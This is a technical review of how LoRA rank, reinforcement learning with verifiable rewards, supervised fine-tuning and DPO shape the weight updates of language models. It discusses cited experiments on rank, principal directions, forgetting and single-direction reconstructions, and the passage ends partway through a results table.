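According to the report, LoRA can match full fine-tuning only if its trained parameters have enough capacity for the information in the data and it is applied to all the layers, especially the matrices that process each token on its own. Applying it only to the attention matrices gave worse results, even with the same number of trained parameters. Large batches (the groups of examples used in each training step) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

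Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved Qwen's mathematics, which would make it harder to tell what the model learned from reinforcement learning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3 8B, the learning curves were almost identical for all ranks and for full fine-tuning. Both methods produced models that wrote longer reasoning, backtracked and checked their own work.

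### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines expected this result because a reward gives a model very little information. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, each sampled answer contributes a change to the weights of the form

change = S × advantage.

S is the change that would make the answer more likely, and the advantage measures how far the answer's reward was above or below average. The model wrote the answer itself, so S contains no new information about what the checker will accept. That information comes only from the advantage, which provides at most one bit per answer if answers can only be right or wrong. It provides less when the result is predictable, about 0.47 bits if the model solves a problem one time in ten and none if it always fails.

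The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million trainable parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than enough to store that information. Supervised fine-tuning can supply far more, since memorising ordinary text takes roughly one bit per token and a worked solution may have thousands of tokens. However, much of this extra information is wording the model doesn't need for solving other problems.

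The argument limits how much a model can learn from the checker, but not how much its behaviour can change. A few bits can be enough to choose between two very different ways of solving a problem, if the model can already produce both.

### Learning with thirteen parameters

If rewards carry so little information, even rank-1 LoRA may be far larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a smaller version called TinyLoRA:

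W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the two strongest singular directions of the original matrix W. Each P is a fixed two-by-two grid of random numbers, and training adjusts only the v's, which many matrices share. The update to each matrix therefore has rank at most two and can only recombine the matrix's strongest existing input and output patterns. Thirteen v's stored as 16-bit numbers take 26 bytes.

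The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been instruction-tuned. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues report a second set of results in which the same model scored 88.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. In that set, training 13 parameters raised the score by only 3.6 points, to 91.8 per cent.

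Harder problems left more room for improvement. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, after reinforcement learning on harder problems:

| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 |

Thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, although the first and last scores come from an earlier study. The method worked less well on other models. With 16 parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 achieved less than a third of the full gain. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

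Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that a worked solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce both. In reinforcement learning, wording that doesn't affect correctness appears in both right and wrong answers, so its effects tend to cancel out over many samples.

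However, this comparison changed more than the training method, because the supervised run used solutions that the model had not written. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions might need a much smaller update. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the text strongly affects how many weights change.

### Random subsets of weights

Fine-tuning can also succeed by training only a random selection of the original weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only 1 per cent of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models, using RLVR on mathematics or on sorting names. They tried 20 random selections, which overlapped no more than expected by chance. Nearly all 20 selections matched or beat full fine-tuning.

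These updates can still have nearly full rank, since training 1 per cent of the weights leaves about nine trainable weights in each row of a matrix with 896 columns. Mukherjee and colleagues showed that a model can be fine-tuned by training only the weights that move in unrestricted training. Training a random selection can also work, so the location of the weights that move doesn't show where a capability has to be.

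Performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning with as little as 0.05 per cent of the weights trainable, then fell sharply at 0.01 per cent. Adewuyi and colleagues propose that only a few combinations of weights have much effect on the model's output probabilities, and that almost any large enough selection of weights can reproduce them. They estimate about 44 such combinations for the 500-million-parameter model on the sorting task. But performance was already failing with 49,000 trainable weights, about a thousand times that number, so the theory doesn't explain where the limit lies. The sparse runs used learning rates at least 100 times higher and collapsed more often.

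### Preference tuning at rank one

These reinforcement learning results may not extend to DPO. A preference label carries at most one bit, but the two answers being compared usually come from people or other models, so the model can also learn from their text.

A small update can still lower DPO's loss. In *LoRTA*, Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on preference pairs with ordinary rank-1 LoRA and with a version that shares parameters across the whole model. At rank 1, the shared version uses the same input and output patterns for every matrix it adapts, and only their strength varies by layer, matrix type and attention head.

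| Method | Trained parameters | DPO loss on new pairs | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 524,000 | 0.44 | 4.08 |
| Rank-1 LoRTA | 4,000 | 0.43 | 4.14 |

DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so both models learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10, so a difference of 0.06 is small. Higher ranks did not improve the results.

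Hounie and colleagues did not compare these models with fully fine-tuned ones, so the experiment doesn't show that 4,000 parameters are enough to learn everything a model can learn from DPO. It also doesn't show whether the models learned to give more accurate answers or to answer in a different style, since either can lower the loss.

### When rank makes a difference

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about small adapters. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with RLVR, using one GPU for up to 24 hours, and compared adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. Rank 8 produced little improvement. At rank 256, the accuracy of DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

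The other models did not follow this pattern. Two general-purpose models improved on easier problems but barely changed on competition problems. Two models with more mathematical or reasoning training got worse on the easier problems at rank 256.

Khan and colleagues attribute DeepScaleR's improvement on the easier problems more to adjusting to the reward than to learning new reasoning abilities. They also suggest that it learned to be concise under a tight limit on answer length. Rank 256 changed the models' uncertainty about the next token up to three times as much as rank 8 did. Some runs had fewer than 300 training steps, so the low-rank models may have needed longer training or a higher learning rate rather than more directions.

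High rank caused the failure in another study. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B with RLVR on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems, using the same training settings for every rank:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3 per cent in the matching run and averaged 73.2 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The differences between ranks 1 and 64 are therefore too small to interpret, but the drop at rank 128 is large enough to interpret.

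A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, by leaving its other 127 directions at zero. A good update was therefore available, so the collapse must come from how training searched for one. The rank at which performance collapsed also depended on the settings. Rank 64 worked with a batch size of 64 but fell to 8.7 per cent with a batch size of 128, which also halved the number of training steps. Thinking Machines used the same base model, tuned the learning rate for each rank and saw no collapse.

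The ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to high-rank adapters earning the reward in degenerate ways, without coherent reasoning. The full paper, from November 2026, is more cautious. It reports that failed high-rank updates concentrated their energy in few directions relative to their permitted rank, but this measure does not separate successful adapters from failed ones. The effective rank, calculated from squared singular values, was 4.7 for the successful rank-8 adapter, 13.8 for the successful rank-64 adapter and 18.0 for the failed rank-256 adapter.

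### Equal scores from different updates

Two models can score equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after supervised fine-tuning, using the whole matrix W and not just the update ΔW. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely resembled those of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the original ones. The researchers called these intruder dimensions.

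The original directions already span the whole space, so an intruder must be a new mixture of them. For example, a direction made of equal parts of 4,096 original directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. Intruders appeared in Llama 2 7B at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048.

The intruders were associated with forgetting. In a series of RoBERTa runs, models with more intruders predicted ordinary pretraining text less well (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then took a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

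LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the single-task comparisons. But it forgot more when RoBERTa learned six tasks in succession, because each round of LoRA added more intruders. Among models with the same accuracy on the target task, those with LoRA's scaling factor fixed at 8 had more intruders and forgot more than those whose scaling factor grew with the rank.

Later work has supported this observation. *VeFA* (2025) found intruder dimensions after LoRA training on several language-understanding tasks, and *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) uses the singular values of the pretrained matrix to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. A low-rank update therefore doesn't always produce one. These results don't contradict those of Thinking Machines, because Thinking Machines compared losses and rewards rather than forgetting.

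### Does a small update mean that nothing new was learned?

The entire 13-parameter update takes 26 bytes, about as many as the plain text "Let's think step by step", which takes 24. That is far too little to hold the procedures for solving mathematics problems, which is strong evidence that nearly all of them were already in the starting model's weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They did not test this, and longer answers can differ in content as well as style.

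Differences between base models also suggest that pretraining matters. Qwen3 8B reached 79 per cent with rank-1 LoRA, but on the same problems Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B reached no more than 4 per cent with any adapter Kazakov and Javat tried. They did not run full fine-tuning on Llama or Apertus, so those models might have learned more from a larger update.

But a small update can add new information. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model on invented facts, then replaced some of them with alternatives chosen at random after pretraining, which the original model could not have known. Limiting the rank of the update sometimes made the edits more effective. Specifying one such edit among 120,000 subjects, six relationships and 400 possible answers takes about 28 bits, so 26 bytes could in principle describe seven edits.

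Small changes can also have large effects on reasoning. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95 per cent, it solves the problem 60 per cent of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce the smallest update that works. Full fine-tuning scored 5 points higher than the 13-parameter version on the six benchmarks, and unrestricted preference tuning may teach a model much that a rank-1 adapter would not.

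## Do supervised, preference and reinforcement training move different directions?

Different kinds of training can produce updates of the same rank, so rank doesn't show whether they change the same parts of a model. Comparing an update with the structure of the weights it changes is more informative. In most such comparisons, SFT disturbs the strongest directions of the pretrained weights more than RLVR does, but much of that difference may be due to the size of the updates and the source of the training text. There is little direct evidence about DPO.

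### Principal directions

The principal directions of a weight matrix are the strongest singular directions of W itself, as opposed to those of the update ΔW. An update follows them if it changes their strength or turns them, and avoids them if it acts mainly on weaker directions. Here are a small weight matrix and two possible updates:

```
W = | 3  0 |      A = | 0  0.0 |      B = | 0.0  0.1 |
    | 0  1 |          | 0  0.1 |          | 0.1  0.0 |
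```

Update A raises the strength of the weaker direction from 1 to 1.1 and leaves the principal direction unchanged. Update B hardly changes either strength (they become 3.005 and 0.995), but it turns both directions by 2.9 degrees.

How far the directions turn also depends on W. If the two strengths in W were 1.1 and 1, update B would turn the directions by 32 degrees. Directions of nearly equal strength turn easily, so a large rotation among them doesn't mean the matrix now does something very different.

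### Where RLVR changes the weights

Zhu and colleagues' rounding-aware count found that SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged, while RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent unchanged. In Qwen3-14B-Base, which developers had trained separately with each method, SFT left 18.8 per cent unchanged and RLVR left 68.3 per cent.

They then compared five RLVR models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but were trained with different algorithms and data, including mathematics and code. For each pair, they measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. If each run changed 60 per cent of the weights, an overlap of 0.58 means about 73 per cent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. The changed weights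 formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices. Training on mathematics and training on code therefore changed many of the same weights, so the location of the changed weights is a poor guide to which skill was trained.

RLVR barely turned the principal directions or changed their singular values, while SFT turned them much further. The same was true of the Qwen3-14B pair, whose mathematics scores were similar. RLVR also changed fewer of the "principal weights", and more of the smallest weights, than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues define principal weights as the entries that are largest when W is rebuilt from its strongest directions alone.

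Neither comparison controls for everything. The Qwen3-14B models had similar scores, but their updates may have differed in size, and a smaller update usually turns directions less. Rounding also hides more changes to large weights than to small ones, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the pattern but argue that it can't be the whole cause, because the training software accumulated changes in 32-bit precision.

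Two training experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on counting changed weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the top half of the principal weights with RLVR, the model learned more slowly and scored worse. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, came close to matching unrestricted training. In the second experiment, they tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions of W. It did no better than ordinary LoRA in 200 steps of RLVR, and it often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

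### What is proved and what is measured

Zhu and colleagues explain these results in three parts, which they call gates. The first is that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, because the model trains on answers it has just produced. They measure this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If a step has a KL divergence of at most K, then approximately

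size of ΔW ≤ √(2K/μ),

where the size is the square root of the update's energy and μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights.

The second part concerns the geometry of the pretrained weights. If θ is the largest angle by which the strongest k directions turn as a group, then

sin θ ≤ σ₁(ΔW) / gap.

σ₁(ΔW) is the largest singular value of the update, and the gap is the difference in strength between direction k and the next one. For update B, the limit is 0.1/2 = 0.05, or 2.9 degrees, which is almost exactly the true rotation. The third part is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

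The proofs cover a single, sufficiently small step. They don't bound the total change over thousands of steps. They also don't show that an update will avoid the principal directions, since a small update that only strengthened the top direction would satisfy both inequalities. A small SFT step would satisfy the second inequality too. The paper's title says that RLVR "provably" learns off the principal directions, but the evidence that it avoids them comes from measurements.

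To test whether the pretrained weights determine where changes occur, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layers compute. They rotated matrices so that the rotations cancelled out, and in one layer they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. After RLVR, the overlap between where changes occurred in this model and in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

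The locations therefore depend on the numbers in the matrices, not just on the training data. But this is weak evidence that the principal directions determine them. Reordering the heads moves their weights, so even the same change to the model's behaviour would appear in a different place. Rotation keeps every singular value the same but changes which individual weights are small enough for a change to survive rounding.

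### Does reinforcement learning undo supervised training?

Developers often run reinforcement learning after SFT, so the second update could partly reverse the first. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, argue that this is mostly what happens. They trained two models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of whether the skill would transfer. These are the success rates under the new rule:

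| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed in either stage, so Jin and colleagues attributed the loss and recovery to rotation of the singular vectors. When they replaced the final Llama model's singular vectors with those of the SFT model, its success rate fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent. The same swap in Qwen lowered the rate only from 19.8 to 19.0 per cent.

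This experiment can't separate the effect of rotation from that of the rest of the update. A matrix is determined by its singular values and singular vectors, so if the values are almost the same, replacing all the vectors with the earlier ones nearly restores the earlier matrix. Llama fell to 10.6 per cent, close to its 9.0 per cent at the end of SFT, as one would expect if the replacement largely undid the reinforcement learning.

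Jin and colleagues found nearly identical rotation curves for SFT and reinforcement learning, but these don't establish a reversal either. The angles have no sign, so turning back and turning further can give the same angle. The cosine between the two updates would be a better test because it would be clearly negative if the second update reversed the first.

Jin and colleagues' curves also conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT rotates weights much more. One possible reason is that Jin and colleagues' SFT was much lighter. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, the same as Zhu and colleagues used in their own RLVR runs, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured released SFT models that had been trained much more heavily.

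*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study with the same lead author, started reinforcement learning from many points in the SFT run. In the main Llama experiment, reinforcement learning restored performance under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of ordinary problems, so training had a useful mix of right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning rarely did better than the best earlier SFT checkpoint.

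The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B on a large set of written-out reasoning and then used RLVR on mathematics problems. Its average on six benchmarks outside the training task was 55.3 per cent at its best point during SFT, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after RLVR. The recovery was uneven across benchmarks, so RLVR did not simply reverse SFT. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and was 52.3 after RLVR. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it fell from 27.7 to 26.4 and then rose to 32.1. A 3-billion-parameter model also regained little on IFEval and finished above its earlier level on SuperGPQA.

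### Who wrote the training text

RLVR trains a model on its own answers, while SFT data usually comes from people or other models. This matters because training has a stronger effect on unlikely tokens. In SFT, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the factor is 0.1 for a token at 90 per cent and 0.99 for one at 1 per cent. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers left most of its weights unchanged.

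The source of the training text also seems to affect forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or RLVR, using dozens of settings. When SFT and RLVR models scored the same on the new task, the RLVR models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks had fallen less. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the share of unchanged weights consistently predicted forgetting.

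Shenfeld and colleagues showed why the choice of answers matters in a smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to classify images of digits as even or odd, and counted any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the network gives "4" a probability of 60 per cent and "8" a probability of 10 per cent for an even image. Reinforcement learning can succeed by raising the probability of "4", but an SFT label of "8" forces the network to make "8" more likely than "4".

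When the researchers chose SFT labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the network's original output probabilities, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. In these experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on which answers the model learned to give, and the algorithm had little separate effect.

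*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting after SFT on answers produced by a model trained with reinforcement learning. But its correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. Training on text close to the model's own outputs may therefore reduce forgetting partly for reasons that KL divergence doesn't measure.

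The kind of feedback also affects the shape of the update, even when a model trains on its own answers. *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model provides feedback on every token. Both methods started from the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest 1 per cent of directions held 88.5 per cent of the update's norm after reinforcement learning and 94.7 per cent after distillation. The update was more concentrated after distillation at all four model sizes.

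### A single direction in the output layer

The way RLVR weights right and wrong answers can also change the shape of an update. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026) studied this in models trained on programming problems, especially in the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. A standard method gives each correct answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the two correct answers total +1.5, the six wrong ones total −1.5, and the overall sum is zero. If developers double the penalty for wrong answers, the overall sum becomes −1.5.

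Early in training, a single direction accounted for 84 to 95 per cent of the energy of the output layer's update under every weighting measured. In a 7-billion-parameter model, that share later fell to about 62 per cent with balanced weighting but stayed between 78 and 96 per cent when failures counted more. The output layer also accounted for around 90 per cent of the whole model's update in the failure-heavy runs, compared with less than 10 per cent in the balanced runs.

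This direction shifts the scores of almost all tokens together, so it has little to do with programming. More than 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary had the same sign in it, including Chinese, Russian and Thai tokens. Decugis and colleagues trace this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Under Adam, a weak but consistent signal can move a weight about as far as a strong one. Tokens that the model almost never writes receive such a signal whenever the positive and negative weights don't cancel. The proof applies to a simplified version of Adam and assumes that rare tokens behave alike.

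The models whose updates were locked in one direction also gave less varied answers. With 100 attempts per problem, the failure-heavy model solved 60.5 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark at least once, compared with 62.5 per cent for the standard balanced method. Another balanced method that put more weight on hard problems reached 66.0 per cent, so variety doesn't depend only on whether the update is locked in one direction. The concentration was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model, at 46 per cent for a mildly failure-heavy weighting and 2 per cent for a balanced one.

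### Where DPO falls

DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of answers, as SFT does, but it also uses bad answers, as reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods by whether the model writes its own answers and whether it also learns from bad ones. Models forgot less when they were trained on answers they had written themselves. If that result carries over, DPO on other models' answers should resemble SFT more than RLVR.

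The little direct evidence available suggests the opposite. Zhu and colleagues measured one DPO model and one model trained with SimPO, a related method, both based on Llama 3 8B-Instruct. The models' principal directions had turned only slightly and their singular values were almost unchanged, as after RLVR. Two models from the same starting point can't show how DPO behaves in general. Any small update would turn the principal directions only slightly, so the result may be due more to the size of the update than to preference training.

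The source of the answers probably matters for DPO too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed far more weights without an SFT stage before it. That stage can make the answers in the preference data more familiar to the model.

DPO's formula also suggests that training on pairs with a longer rejected answer might produce the locked direction that Decugis and colleagues found. For each pair, DPO gives every token in the preferred answer a positive weight, which makes it more likely, and every token in the rejected answer a negative weight of the same size. These weights sum to zero if the answers are equally long, but the total is negative if the rejected answer is longer, as it was in the failure-heavy RLVR runs. Researchers could test this by training the same model on pairs that differ only in which answer is longer, then measuring how much of the output layer's update lies in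 one direction.

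## Which part of an update carries the change in behaviour?

An update usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, but a direction's strength doesn't show how it affects behaviour. To find out, researchers split an update, add one piece to the base model and test the result. After preference tuning, the strongest directions alone change behaviour a great deal, but adding them doesn't reproduce the tuned model and can make the base model worse. After RLVR, one direction per matrix can reproduce nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, but only when researchers scale it to several times its strength in the trained model.

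### Splitting an update

For each weight matrix, researchers choose how many of the strongest directions, k, to include in the head:

head = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

tail = ΔW − head.

They then build one model with the weights W + head and another with W + tail, and compare both with the base model (W) and the tuned model (W + head + tail).

Adding the tail to the base model gives the same weights as removing the head from the tuned model, so testing W + tail shows both what the tail does alone and what the tuned model loses without its head. The separate effects of the head and tail need not sum to the effect of the full update, because a model's layers are nonlinear and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. A tail that doesn't change the base model's behaviour could still have a large effect when the head is present.

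### Head and tail after DPO

Zhang and colleagues used this method on two DPO runs that started from the same base model. The training tasks were synthetic, with answers that a program could check. The "Direct" run used mostly tasks that need a simple lookup or short calculation, while the "Deliberate" run used more tasks that need several explicit steps. Both runs trained LoRA updates of rank 64, which the researchers split into a head of 16 directions and a tail of 48.

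They tested each model on familiar tasks like those in its training data, on unfamiliar tasks, and on trap tasks that catch models taking shortcuts or deliberating too much. An answer counted only if the text after a fixed marker was exactly right. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the standard wording of the tasks:

| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
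| Direct, full update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Direct, head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct, tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Deliberate, full update | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Deliberate, head only | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Deliberate, tail only | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The tail-only models stayed within 3 points of the base model, while the head-only models moved far from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the main change in behaviour. But in the Direct run, the head alone cut accuracy on familiar tasks from 16.1 to 0.7 per cent, whereas the full update raised it to 22.6. Adding the tail to the head therefore raised accuracy by about 22 points, even though the tail alone barely affected the base model.

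The Deliberate head was more useful because it doubled accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, though adding the tail removed that benefit. It also did much worse than the base model on familiar tasks. Under the strict scoring, a head that disturbed the answer marker would lose nearly all its points even if the model still solved the problems, so the low scores could reflect a loss of format or a loss of ability.

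Zhang and colleagues measured how similar two models were by their average difference across six scores, two for each kind of task, one with the standard wording and one reworded. The fully tuned model differed from its head-only version by 20.5 points in the Direct run and 12.5 in the Deliberate run. By the same measure, the fully tuned models were only 10.2 and 11.1 points from the base model, so both were closer to it than to their head-only versions. The head causes a large change in the scores, but not the same change as the full DPO update.

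The researchers also combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. The Deliberate head with the Direct tail differed by 3.2 points from the Deliberate head alone and by 10.8 from the full Deliberate model. The Direct head with the Deliberate tail differed by 3.4 points from the Direct head alone, but by 18.3 from the full Direct model and 18.7 from the full Deliberate one. Zhang and colleagues describe the mixed models as following the run that supplied the head, but more precisely, they behaved like that head with no tail. A tail from the other run did not have the same effect as the head's own tail, so each tail seems to complement the head from its own run.

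### Training without the head or the tail

A piece that matters little in the finished model might still matter during training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by editing the update after every training step. In head-only training they kept the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update and deleted the rest, and in tail-only training they deleted those 16. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

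| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 6.8 | 29.4 |
| Direct, unrestricted | 27.8 | 11.5 | 50.6 |
| Direct, head-only training | 16.3 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| Deliberate, unrestricted | 32.5 | 6.6 | 56.5 |
| Deliberate, head-only training | 19.8 | 2.3 | 31.8 |

Head-only training achieved 17 per cent of the usual gain on familiar tasks in the Direct run and 32 per cent in the Deliberate run. On unfamiliar tasks, both head-only models scored below the base model. Zhang and colleagues infer that the tail helps a model to finish learning and to keep its range of abilities. However, the results for unfamiliar tasks are not very stable, since the unrestricted Direct model beat the base model on them in this experiment but not in the earlier one.

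A shortage of directions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since rank-1 LoRA was enough to lower DPO's loss in Hounie and colleagues' experiment. The editing itself may also have contributed to the shortfall. It changes the trained parameters after every step, but common training algorithms choose the next step using a running average kept for each parameter, and those averages no longer match the edited parameters. A run with ordinary rank-16 LoRA would show how much of the shortfall comes from the editing.

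Tail-only training left every score exactly the same as in the base model. This is weak evidence about the tail, because after each step the procedure deletes whatever has grown strongest, so a useful direction cannot build up.

LoRA also limited all these updates to a low rank. The tail contained 48 directions, whereas full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would leave 4,080 directions outside a head of 16. A tail that large might have a much greater effect by itself. Zhang and colleagues found a strong head and a remaining tail in 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, including GRPO runs and models with 8 billion parameters, but all of those runs used LoRA too.

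### One direction per matrix after RLVR

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied full fine-tuning across eight models and five reinforcement learning algorithms, along with supervised fine-tuning and distillation. They kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, rescaled it, and added it to the base model. For the reinforcement learning updates, the resulting models averaged 99 per cent of the fully trained models' performance.

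This figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gain. Suppose a base model scores 60 per cent, the trained model 80 and the one-direction model 76. The one-direction model has 95 per cent of the trained model's accuracy but only 80 per cent of the gain. The base model, which has none of the gain, would have 75 per cent of the trained model's accuracy.

Two other results show that a single direction carries most of the gain. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself. Its win rate against another language model rose from 3 per cent early in training to 65 per cent at the end, and its one-direction version won 62 per cent of games. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on MATH from 62.0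 to 76.2 per cent. A model rebuilt from one direction per matrix scored 75.8 per cent, keeping 97 per cent of the improvement.

Much of the effect seems to come from how an answer begins. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of the one-direction model's answer and let it continue, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. The words on which the trained and base models differed were often openings such as "Alright" or words that signal a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait". The base model could apparently work out most of the solution itself, given a good start.

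### The direction was amplified

The rescaling changes what these experiments can prove. Cai and colleagues multiplied the strongest direction until it had the same "L2 norm" as the whole update. They must have meant the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the energy. The term can also mean a matrix's largest singular value, but an update and its strongest direction have the same largest singular value. Under that definition the rescaling would do nothing, and the strongest direction would always hold 100 per cent of the update's norm, whereas Cai and colleagues report 19.3 per cent after one kind of RLVR. A follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, specifies the Frobenius norm and notes that the direction would be too small to have an effect without the rescaling.

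If p₁ is the direction's share of the energy, the multiplier is

1/√p₁,

which is also the square root of the stable rank. A share of 19.3 per cent of the norm is 3.7 per cent of the energy, so the researchers made the direction about five times as strong as it was in the trained model. The GRPO updates in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, with stable ranks of 60 to 103, would need a multiplier of 8 to 10.

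The tested model therefore contains an amplified piece of the update. Its performance shows that the direction can improve reasoning, but not that the direction produces the trained model's ability at its original strength. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, which is still 3.6 times the original strength of a direction with 19.3 per cent of the norm. They also tested other strong directions one at a time, and these improved reasoning too, though less than the strongest one. The trained model may therefore get its ability from the combined, fairly weak effects of many directions that change its behaviour in the same way.

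Ji and colleagues ran the controls that separate direction from strength, in a different setting. They added 5 per cent of a language model's RLVR update to a model that also processes images, then tested it on MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematics questions with pictures:

| What they added from the RLVR update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7 |
| Full update | 76.7 |
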